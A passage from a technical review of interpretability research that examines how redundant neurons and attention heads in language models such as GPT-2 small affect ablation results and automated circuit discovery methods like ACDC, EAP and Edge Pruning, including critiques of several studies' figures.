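| Range of the smallest flipping subsets, in neurons | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Smallest flipping subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
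| Flipped questions with flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

In eight of the 28 cases, the top-scoring neuron alone was enough to flip the answer. This doesn't mean the neuron produces the answer by itself, since many others may also be needed.

Disturbing either of two subsets that share no neurons can be enough to break the answer. This doesn't make the subsets backups for each other. If they were, disturbing only one would leave the answer intact.

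Additive effects explain most of this pattern. In all three models, the summed effects of the neurons, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold Yavuz set. With additive effects, the same neurons can contain several non-overlapping subsets that flip the answer, or none, depending on the model's initial confidence. Suppose removing each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3, removing any four neurons flips the answer, so the group can be split into three such subsets. If it starts at 7, flipping the answer requires removing eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four.

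The results fit this explanation. Separate flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with margins below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and treats this comparison as exploratory.

These neurons were more specific to their questions than the ones in the capital city experiment. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different question, using values from that question's own first step, the median effect was between 9% and 18% of the margin, compared with over 150% on the original question. But patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85–92%, so much of the original effect came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

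The experiments don't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and they cover only small models and at most 11 questions per model. The interventions acted only at the last token of the prompt. In the two-step experiment, the arithmetic was imprecise enough to hide small interactions. Yavuz judged the separate flipping subsets by their effect on the margin and didn't check the model's generated text. The main limitation for studying redundancy is that Yavuz's selection method favoured neurons with effects of their own, so it probably left out perfect substitutes, which have none.

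### Interactions between heads in the indirect object task

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested combinations of attention heads in GPT-2 small. They chose ten heads from the indirect object circuit and ran the model with each of the 1,024 possible subsets intact, mean-ablating the rest of the ten. They repeated this with five sets of prompts.

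Let g(i | C) be the increase in the logit difference when head i starts working and the heads in C already work. The team gives each head three scores:

- Uniqueness: U = the smallest g(i | C) over all sets C
- Redundancy: R = g(i | no other heads) − U
- Synergy: S = the largest g(i | C) − g(i | no other heads)

These scores separate the three cases in the toy model. In the OR case, a component adds 4 by itself and 0 when the other component already works, so R = 4 and the other scores are 0. In the AND case, S = 4 and the others are 0. In the sum, U = 2 and the others are 0.

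Aghilar and colleagues argue that one signed number per pair can't represent these properties. Their main example is a function of three inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output unless the third is also known. Some standard interaction scores give every pair zero, which hides the three-way dependence. Others spread it over the pairs as values of ±¼.

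The measured effect of head 9.9 depends on which other heads are active. This name mover makes the largest direct contribution to the answer in the intact model, but restoring it with the other nine heads ablated changed the logit difference by −0.05. In its best context, restoring it added 0.53. The effect probably varies because the head needs the S-inhibition heads to steer its attention to the right name. Aghilar and colleagues call it nearly invisible to ordinary patching, but their baseline restores one head while the others are ablated, which is a different test from removing 9.9 from an intact model.

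For each pair of heads, the team computed the interaction in every context formed by the other heads. They used the opposite sign from I because they measured gains from adding heads. A pair's synergy is its largest interaction in one direction and its redundancy is the largest in the other, so a pair can have both. Their definition of redundancy therefore includes true substitutes. They extended the analysis to 26 heads, 23 of which are in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published.

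| Pairs of heads | Ten heads: synergy / redundancy | 26 heads: synergy / redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 / 0.165 | 0.203 / 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 / 0.039 | 0.148 / 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 / 0.003 | 0.475 / 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 / 0.226 | 0.198 / 0.244 |

The paper concludes that heads with the same role are mostly redundant, while heads with different roles work together. Only the second claim fits the numbers well. Induction and S-inhibition heads have the strongest synergy in both the ten-head and 26-head analyses, as expected when one head reads the other's output. But among the ten heads, those with the same role had more synergy than redundancy, and among the 26, the two were nearly equal. The strongest redundancy among the ten was between heads with different roles, duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction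 head 5.5. That redundancy makes sense because both heads detect, by different routes, that "John" has occurred before.

Two heads can also have a high redundancy score because they oppose each other. In the 26-head analysis, redundancy exceeded synergy by 0.877 on average for pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head. The negative heads suppress the name that the S-inhibition heads help to select, so the two types don't do the same job. This resembles the example of P and N, where opposition produces a positive I.

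The exact values may be unreliable. The paper gives 0.193 as the net synergy of its strongest pair, heads 5.5 and 7.3, but 0.380 as the average for the induction and S-inhibition pairs. These figures can't both be correct if they measure the same quantity. Each pair's scores are also maxima over many contexts, so they may come from unusual combinations of missing heads and be poor evidence about the intact model.

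### The cost of testing groups

Each additional component doubles the number of subsets. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 subsets of ten heads on all five sets of prompts in about 21 minutes on one CPU. At that speed, the 67 million subsets of 26 heads would take more than six months for a single set of prompts. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many for any computer to run.

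Random sampling is a good way to check whether effects are roughly additive. A researcher can measure the effect of removing each component alone, add these effects to predict the result of removing random groups, and compare the predictions with the measured results. Random sampling is much worse at finding a particular pair of substitutes, because a random set of five heads from GPT-2 small contains a given pair only about once in 1,030 draws.

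Sampling also biases scores that depend on extremes. A head's smallest contribution may occur in a set the researcher never tried, so the sampled minimum tends to be too high. A sample can show that a head is dispensable in some context, but a head that matters in every sampled set may still be dispensable in one that wasn't tried.

Measuring the interaction between two heads takes four measurements: both heads working, each working alone, and neither working. A researcher can reduce noise by keeping the other heads the same across all four. On the ten-head set, this reduced the variance by a median factor of 886 compared with drawing the state of the other heads separately for each measurement.

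Greedy search builds a group by repeatedly adding the component whose removal does the most further damage. Choosing five of 144 heads this way takes 710 runs, compared with 481 million possible sets of five. But if A and B are perfect substitutes, removing either one alone does no damage, so the search ranks them no higher than irrelevant heads. Some automated circuit searches can miss substitutes for the same reason. Greedy search does better when the remaining components only partly compensate for a removal, because removing each substitute then does some damage. A researcher can also run the search in reverse, starting with every component ablated and restoring the most helpful one at each step. This finds substitutes easily but can miss components that work only together.

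A hypothesis about what the components do can save more runs than either method. Once a researcher knows which three heads are the name movers, removing all three and rescoring each remaining head by ablation takes 141 runs, compared with 144 to score every head initially.

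## Automated circuit discovery: what it keeps when two parts do the same job

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. That is far too many to test by hand, so researchers use programs to decide which edges to keep. Most of these programs prune edges greedily, estimate their effects from gradients, or learn a mask over them. Each approach treats duplicates differently, which is easiest to see in the OR case. Two edges, A and B, feed the output, which equals 4 × min(1, a + b), where a and b are 1 for a clean signal and 0 for a corrupted one.

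### Greedy pruning

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole model and removes edges in these steps:

1. The researcher supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ.
2. The program starts at the output and works back towards the input, one component at a time.
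3. At each component, it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces what each edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and reruns the model.
4. If this moves the predictions further from the full model's by less than τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise the program restores it.

With G for the full model, H for what remains of it and e for the edge under test, ACDC removes e when

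D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

In the OR case, suppose ACDC visits A first. Corrupting A leaves the output at 4 because B still works, so ACDC removes A. Corrupting B then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If ACDC visits B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer they built to contain an OR gate, where ACDC kept only one of the two inputs. They write that many easy fixes exist, but they prioritized explaining real language models.

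The researcher chooses the visiting order. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within each layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Among the heads that feed GPT-2 small's output, it would therefore test backup head 10.10 before name mover 10.0, but name mover 9.9 before backup head 9.0. On one task, in which a small model continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by visiting each layer's heads in the opposite order.

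When a backup is only partial, ACDC can keep the backup and drop the main component. In the earlier example, B supplies 2.8 of A's 4 when A is missing, so removing A lowers the output by 1.2. If the threshold is 2 (measured on the output, for simplicity) and ACDC tests A first, it removes A. Removing B would then lower the output by 2.8, so B stays. A researcher who examined the resulting circuit would describe a component that contributes nothing in the intact model. With a threshold of 1, ACDC keeps A whichever component it tests first.

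On real tasks, ACDC has been more precise than thorough. In one run on the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, but Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges. Some of the other 194 may be unnecessary, since that version connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

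ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers. Removing one raises the logit difference, so a search that scores circuits on keeping that difference high doesn't penalize the removal. KL divergence counts changes in either direction, but when Conmy and colleagues used it, they recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

### Gradient estimates

ACDC reruns the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied to circuit discovery, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every edge. For an edge from component u to component v,

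score = (z′ − z) · ∇L,

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top k.

EAP's estimates can be poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, the two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest, but ACDC can't restore duplicates that EAP has already discarded.

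In the OR case, ACDC keeps one of the two edges, but EAP discards both. When a and b are both 1, the output has stopped rising, so both slopes are zero and both edges score 0.

Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough in practice.

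In the OR case, suppose that blending the prompts raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The output's slope with respect to each signal is 4 until both reach 0.5, then 0. The average slope is 2, so A and B each score 2, and the scores add up to the full output of 4. With only five blends, two fall on the rising part and three on the flat part, so A and B each score 1.6. In a real model, earlier layers may not raise the two signals so evenly.

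Averaging keeps both duplicates in the ranking, but their scores no longer show that they are duplicates. The AND case and the sum give the same average:

| Score of each edge | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on the clean prompt | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Slope on the corrupted prompt | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average from corrupted to clean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The slopes at the two ends distinguish the three cases, so reporting both is more informative than reporting only their average.

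On real tasks, the averaging helped most where EAP had failed badly. In one task, the model must produce a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". When limited to 100 or 200 edges, EAP chose edges so disconnected that none remained after Hanna and colleagues removed the dead ends. EAP-IG and the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needed. On the indirect object task, however, both gradient methods reached only about 60% of the full model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

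### Learned masks

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem. They leave the model's weights unchanged and give each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. The receiving component then gets

z × (clean signal) + (1 − z) × (corrupted signal)

along that edge. Training adjusts all the masks together to bring the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while a penalty pushes the number of edges down. At the end, edges whose masks exceed a cut-off, such as 0.5, form the circuit.

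The penalty removes duplicates. In the OR case, suppose the training objective is

(4 − output) + λ × (number of edges kept),

where λ is the price of an edge. Keeping both edges costs 2λ, keeping one costs λ, and keeping neither costs 4. For any λ between 0 and 4, the best circuit has one edge. Nothing in the objective favours A over B, so the masks' starting values can decide which survives.

Edge Pruning finds more faithful circuits than the other two methods when sentences vary. Bhaskar and colleagues ran all three on 200 indirect object examples drawn from 30 templates and kept about 3.4% of the edges:

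| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so Edge Pruning was the only method to beat that here.

The method also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, a circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated logical expressions such as "(not False) and True" with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the model gave the same answer 90% of the time. This is good evidence that those edges can do most of the task, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them, because the remaining edges may contain substitutes.

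Bhaskar and colleagues report that runs from different random starts produced circuits of similar size and faithfulness. The circuits could still differ, since in the OR case a circuit with only A has the same size and faithfulness as one with only B. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent what the full model computes.

### Searching from both directions

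All three methods normally use noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out how the same methods behave with denoising instead, and tested the results on a one-layer transformer. Both approaches fully recover sum structures, but only noising fully recovers AND structures and only denoising fully recovers OR structures.

| Method | Direction | AND | OR | Sum |
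|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning | Noising | All | One edge | All |
| Gradient estimate | Noising | All | None | All |
| Learned masks | Noising | All | One edge | All |
| Greedy pruning | Denoising | One edge | All | All |
| Gradient estimate | Denoising | None | All | All |
| Learned masks | Denoising | One edge | All | All |

The gradient rows describe plain EAP and match the slopes at the clean and corrupted ends in the earlier table. A greedy denoising search starts with both edges corrupted. In the AND case, restoring A changes nothing, so the search excludes A from the circuit but leaves it restored. Restoring B then produces the full output, so the search adds only B to the circuit.

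Chen and colleagues combine the two directions by adding each edge's two effects. For ACDC, they add the change in KL divergence from corrupting the edge in a clean run to the change from restoring it in a corrupted run. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they learn two sets of masks and average them, because training on both goals at once caused conflicts.

They also classify edges by comparing the separate noising and denoising circuits. An edge counts as part of an AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, part of an OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and part of a sum if it appears in both. To check these labels on the indirect object task, they removed one or two edges that fed the same component. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two sum edges did much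 more damage than removing one.

The labels depend on each search's cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some sum edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but the two searches can still differ in strictness. Partial backups are also hard to classify. In the example where B supplies 2.8 when A is missing, a threshold of 1 puts A in both circuits and B only in the denoising one. A would count as part of a sum and B as part of an OR, although both belong to the same arrangement.

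To measure completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and test what remains. If a circuit contains A but not its duplicate B, removing the circuit leaves B and the model still works. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing those found by noising with the same number of edges. The difference was largest for EAP, as we would expect if plain gradients miss OR structures altogether.

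A circuit can also pass this test while leaving out one edge of an AND, because removing the other edge is enough to break the AND. Researchers therefore also need to run the circuit by itself, and in that test the combined search brought little improvement for ACDC or Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

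The OR structures found in the indirect object task usually linked backup paths. In these structures, the edges into a given component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover. AND structures usually joined heads with different roles, such as previous-token and duplicate-token heads feeding an induction head. The three name movers contributed additively to the output, which fits the nearly additive losses in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

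These patterns come from inspecting ACDC's circuits for one task, so they may not hold generally. They also concern edges into a single component, whereas Aghilar and colleagues measured how pairs of heads affect the final output. Two heads can be interchangeable for one downstream component while another depends on both, which may be why Aghilar and colleagues found a less consistent link between shared roles and redundancy.

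### When a small sufficient circuit is enough

Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every sum edge and exactly one edge from each OR. Even an ideal search that optimised faithfulness and size would therefore always drop the duplicates.

Researchers still have good reasons to want a circuit that leaves out a duplicate part. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal part of the model that is faithful to its behaviour, and note that larger circuits are harder to interpret. Conmy and colleagues add that a circuit with fewer edges is less likely to contain components that play no part in the task. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism, describing one may explain how the model gets its answer, and describing the second would add little.

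This defence works for claims about how the model can produce the behaviour. It doesn't support the prediction that disabling the circuit will stop the behaviour, and in the OR case that prediction is false. It also depends on the duplicates working in the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads, for example, detect the repeated name in different ways, so a circuit with only one of them could be faithful on the test sentences and still misdescribe how the model handles other sentences.

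Hanna and colleagues try to include more of the mechanism by keeping edges with large negative scores as well as large positive ones, but they don't claim their circuits are complete. They argue that many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness, while one that is also complete should be close to unique. But testing completeness takes a lot of computation, and it isn't clear which parts to remove in the test.

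### How the replacement value changes the circuit

The circuit also depends on what a search method substitutes for the signals on the edges it removes. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs with a tool called Tracr, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zero, but did poorly when it used signals from corrupted prompts.

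The Python documentation task gave the opposite result. Here the model has to predict the next variable name, and the full model's average logit difference was 0.48. At the same threshold, the two replacements produced very different circuits:

| Replacement | Edges kept | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Zero | 177 | 3.35 | −2.90 |

The zero-ablation circuit had more edges, yet on average it favoured the wrong answer. Neither replacement is therefore best for every model.

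Corrupted prompts can reveal only edges whose signals differ between the two prompts. In the compiled models, some components depend on a token's position but not on which token it is. Swapping the tokens left those components' outputs unchanged, so ACDC couldn't find them until Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information too. If a corrupted prompt changes A's signal but not B's, a search can find only A, even when B fully duplicates it.

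Agreement with hand-found circuits also doesn't show which method is right. When Conmy and colleagues tested their 37-edge reconstruction of the hand-found documentation circuit, its logit difference was −1.6. A method that reproduced this circuit exactly would get a perfect overlap score, even though the circuit gets the task wrong.

### How the methods compare now

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, is a common test that doesn't require a circuit found by hand. It covers four models and four tasks. For each method, it builds circuits of increasing size and plots their faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. One score, CPR, is the area under this curve and rewards edges that help performance. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits that outperform the model.

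According to Nikankin and colleagues, EAP-IG got the best results on most of the benchmark's models and tasks. Their method keeps EAP-IG's scores but improves the selection of edges. One version reserves part of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaces greedy selection with an exact optimiser. On the indirect object task, this version reduced CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 small, but increased it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2.

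The exact optimiser was much better than greedy selection at maximising the total score of the chosen edges, but this barely improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't reflect the edges' true importance well enough. Interactions between edges could cause the same problem even if each score were accurate. In the OR case, A has an EAP-IG score of 2, yet a circuit with A alone produces the full output of 4. Adding B raises the total score without changing the output.

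Both MIB scores can be higher when a method ranks duplicates far apart. Suppose a third edge, C, adds 1 to the OR output of 4. If a method ranks the edges A, C, B, its two-edge circuit already produces the full 5. Ranking them A, B, C scores worse because B duplicates A, so the two-edge circuit produces only 4.

A removal test would favour the second ranking, because corrupting A and B leaves an output of 1 while corrupting A and C leaves 4. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, appear to use such a test, corrupting the top-ranked heads and measuring how quickly performance falls. However, one definition in the paper describes restoring heads in a corrupted run, which would favour different rankings. The paper compares EAP, EAP-IG and a new method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

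Spectral Circuit Analysis computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt. It then scores each head by its share in the gradient patterns that recur across prompts, so it can rank heads without corrupted prompts. It did about as well as EAP-IG on most of the GPT-2 tasks, but on three of them EAP-IG needed fewer heads to produce the same drop in performance.

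Zhang and colleagues also checked the rankings against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for the indirect object task. For both EAP-IG and Spectral Circuit Analysis, the top ten heads all belonged to this known circuit, but the circuit's other sixteen heads fell outside the top ten.

Repeating Spectral Circuit Analysis with three random seeds gave slightly weaker results. On average, 93% of the top ten heads were in the known circuit. The circuit contains 26 heads, and 62% of the top 26 (16 heads) belonged to it, so ten known heads were missing. The EAP methods did better over the whole ranking, largely because they placed more induction and duplicate-token heads between about 15th and 50th.

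A perfect top ten is also weak evidence that a method finds backups, because a method could rank all eight backup heads near the bottom and still get ten out of ten. Under Spectral Circuit Analysis, the three name movers had an average rank of 2.3 and the four S-inhibition heads an average of 5.8. These seven heads must therefore have taken most of the first seven places, which left three of the top ten for the other 19 known heads.

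## Repeating the search: whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

An automated search returns one circuit, but when two edges are interchangeable, which one the search keeps can depend on the testing order or a random starting value. Running the search again can therefore produce a different circuit that does the task equally well.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit, so the result doesn't depend on the search method. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, which map true/false inputs to a true/false output. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and many of those circuits had more than one valid interpretation. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Language models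 have too many possible circuits to check them all, so researchers repeat the search and compare the results.

### Penalising overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP, a learned-mask method that puts zeros on the dropped edges, so that the circuit has to work entirely by itself. As in Edge Pruning, each edge e has a mask value between 0 and 1, written σ(l_e), where l_e is a number that the search adjusts. Once one search has found a circuit R, the next search minimises

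loss = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The first three terms favour a circuit that does the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term is new:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. This term makes the edges of the first circuit more expensive to use again. If the first search kept edge A of an OR pair, the second will prefer B.

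On the indirect object task, this method produced two circuits that both chose the right name every time:

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On the other benchmarks, which mostly test grammar, overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

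Chen, Jin and colleagues call these overlaps close to chance, but the two circuits in GPT-2 small share about twice as many edges as random circuits of the same sizes would, even though the search penalised sharing. Two random sets of n₁ and n₂ edges, drawn from N edges, share about n₁n₂/N, which here is 46 edges, or an overlap of 1.9%. The two circuits overlap much more in components (64%) than in edges, but each contains about 70% of the model's components, so chance alone would give about 54%.

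The paper argues that both circuits are active in normal operation and so differ from backup heads. The last row of the table casts doubt on this, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. The second circuit may need some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit when the rest isn't zeroed. Removing only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

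### Twenty runs and eleven edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. With different random starts and no penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. They conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is a strict criterion. If the runs are independent, an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of appearing in all of them. An important edge can easily be excluded, so it would be more informative to report how many runs contained each edge.

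The 11 recurring edges are far more than chance would produce, since 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. With everything else zeroed, these 11 edges were still enough for the model to pick the right name more than 90% of the time. They look like a small common core, at least for the narrow task of choosing between two names.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that many circuits should exist. It assumes that the effects of a circuit's parts add up, and describes each circuit by its effect on D numbers, one for each output on each prompt. Rounding these numbers to the nearest multiple of δ sorts the circuits into cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell and therefore have nearly the same effect. For circuits with s parts, the proof allows for up to

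(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells,

where B is a limit on the effect of any one part and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

This condition is very hard to meet. The expression in brackets is at least 2, so the proof needs at least 2^D cells. A model like GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts by the proof's count (12 heads and one MLP in each of 12 layers), so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With more than 156 prompts, the proof guarantees nothing, even with only one number per prompt, so the evidence for multiple circuits has to come from the experiments.

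### The three-edge circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found a path of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

This is a strange result, because head 10.7 normally pushes against the right answer. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the wiring suggests an explanation. The circuit supplies the head's values but nothing to its queries or keys. These are then the same at every position, so the head should attend equally to all n tokens. Suppose it lowers a name's logit by s per unit of attention. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so

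logit difference = (−s/n) − (−2s/n) = s/n.

The difference is positive because the head suppresses "John" twice, so "Mary" scores higher. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and so suppresses the right answer. If this explanation is correct, how the three-edge circuit gets its answers depends on the rest of the model being zeroed. Its accuracy would then show what the head can do in isolation but would be misleading about the head's role in the intact model.

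Chen, Jin and colleagues also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact model:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These results are odd for a chain, where cutting any link should stop the signal and a second cut should add little. For example, cutting the edge from head 10.7 to the output already removes the head's direct effect. Cutting the edge into its values as well can then matter only through later components that read the head's output, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains this. The paper uses the single cuts as evidence that none of the three edges is indispensable, but someone should reproduce the table before relying on it.

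### Different circuits that work interchangeably

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search without penalizing overlap. In their main task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, based on how common they were in the training data, or from a control set that mixed the bands. The team produced 75 circuits by running ACDC on three fresh sets of words for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

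The circuits differed considerably between runs, especially in the largest model, where pairs of circuits from the same condition had an average overlap of 0.385 and only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs. But these differences hardly affected performance. Across the five models, circuits did 99–102% as well on data from another run of the same condition as on data from their own run.

Circuits found under one condition also worked under others, though less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The rarer-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", transfer from rarer to common words was not consistently better than the reverse.

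Whether the circuits shared a common core depended on how strictly the team defined a core. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy can produce this gap. Suppose the behaviour needs only one of two edges, A or B, and three searches keep A while the other two keep B. The strict core then fails because it contains neither edge, but the core of edges found in at least three circuits works because it contains A.

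Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the edges outside the strict core were specialised. They added one condition's edges to the strict core and compared the gain on that condition with the gain on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same condition and 0.733 on the others. The paper describes the added edges as specific to one condition, but in all five models the same-condition gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, to three decimal places. The test therefore seems to have added every edge in that condition's circuit outside the strict core, including some that three other conditions also used. The result is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about edges that only one condition used.

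To check that their method could detect real differences, the team trained small transformers on two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule scored only 58% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

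### Keeping edges or keeping components

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the evaluation leaves intact. If a search selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps the clean signal on that edge alone. Source-level evaluation keeps it on all 100, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation can change the conclusion. In the largest model, the strict core scored 12.4% at edge level and 97.4% at source level, so a researcher using source-level evaluation would have thought it was nearly complete. The difference was 85 percentage points in that model and 22 points in the smallest.

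Source-level evaluation is still useful for claims about components. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads were enough by keeping the heads' outputs rather than a selected list of edges. Only an edge-level test can show that the connections in a circuit diagram are enough.

### Why one study finds a core and the other does not

The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they differ in several ways that affect overlap:

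| | Chen, Jin and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Choose between two names | Produce one word from the whole vocabulary |
| Search method | Learned masks | ACDC |
| What the circuit has to match | The right answer | The model's predictions for all words |
| Signal on dropped edges | Zero | Value from a corrupted prompt |
| Penalty for overlap | Yes | No |
| Definition of the core | Edges in all 20 runs | Edges in at least three of five conditions |

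The penalty explains part of the difference. Without it, two runs on the indirect object task had an overlap of 18.5% instead of 4.1%. That is still well below about 37%, the lowest average overlap Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their main task.

The loss function seems to matter more. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the indirect object task with two different losses. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.34 when they had to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, and 0.064 when they only had to favour the right answer. The researchers attribute the apparent stability under the first loss to edges that have little to do with the task. But the narrower loss may also allow circuits that, probably like the three-edge circuit, choose the right name without working as the model does.

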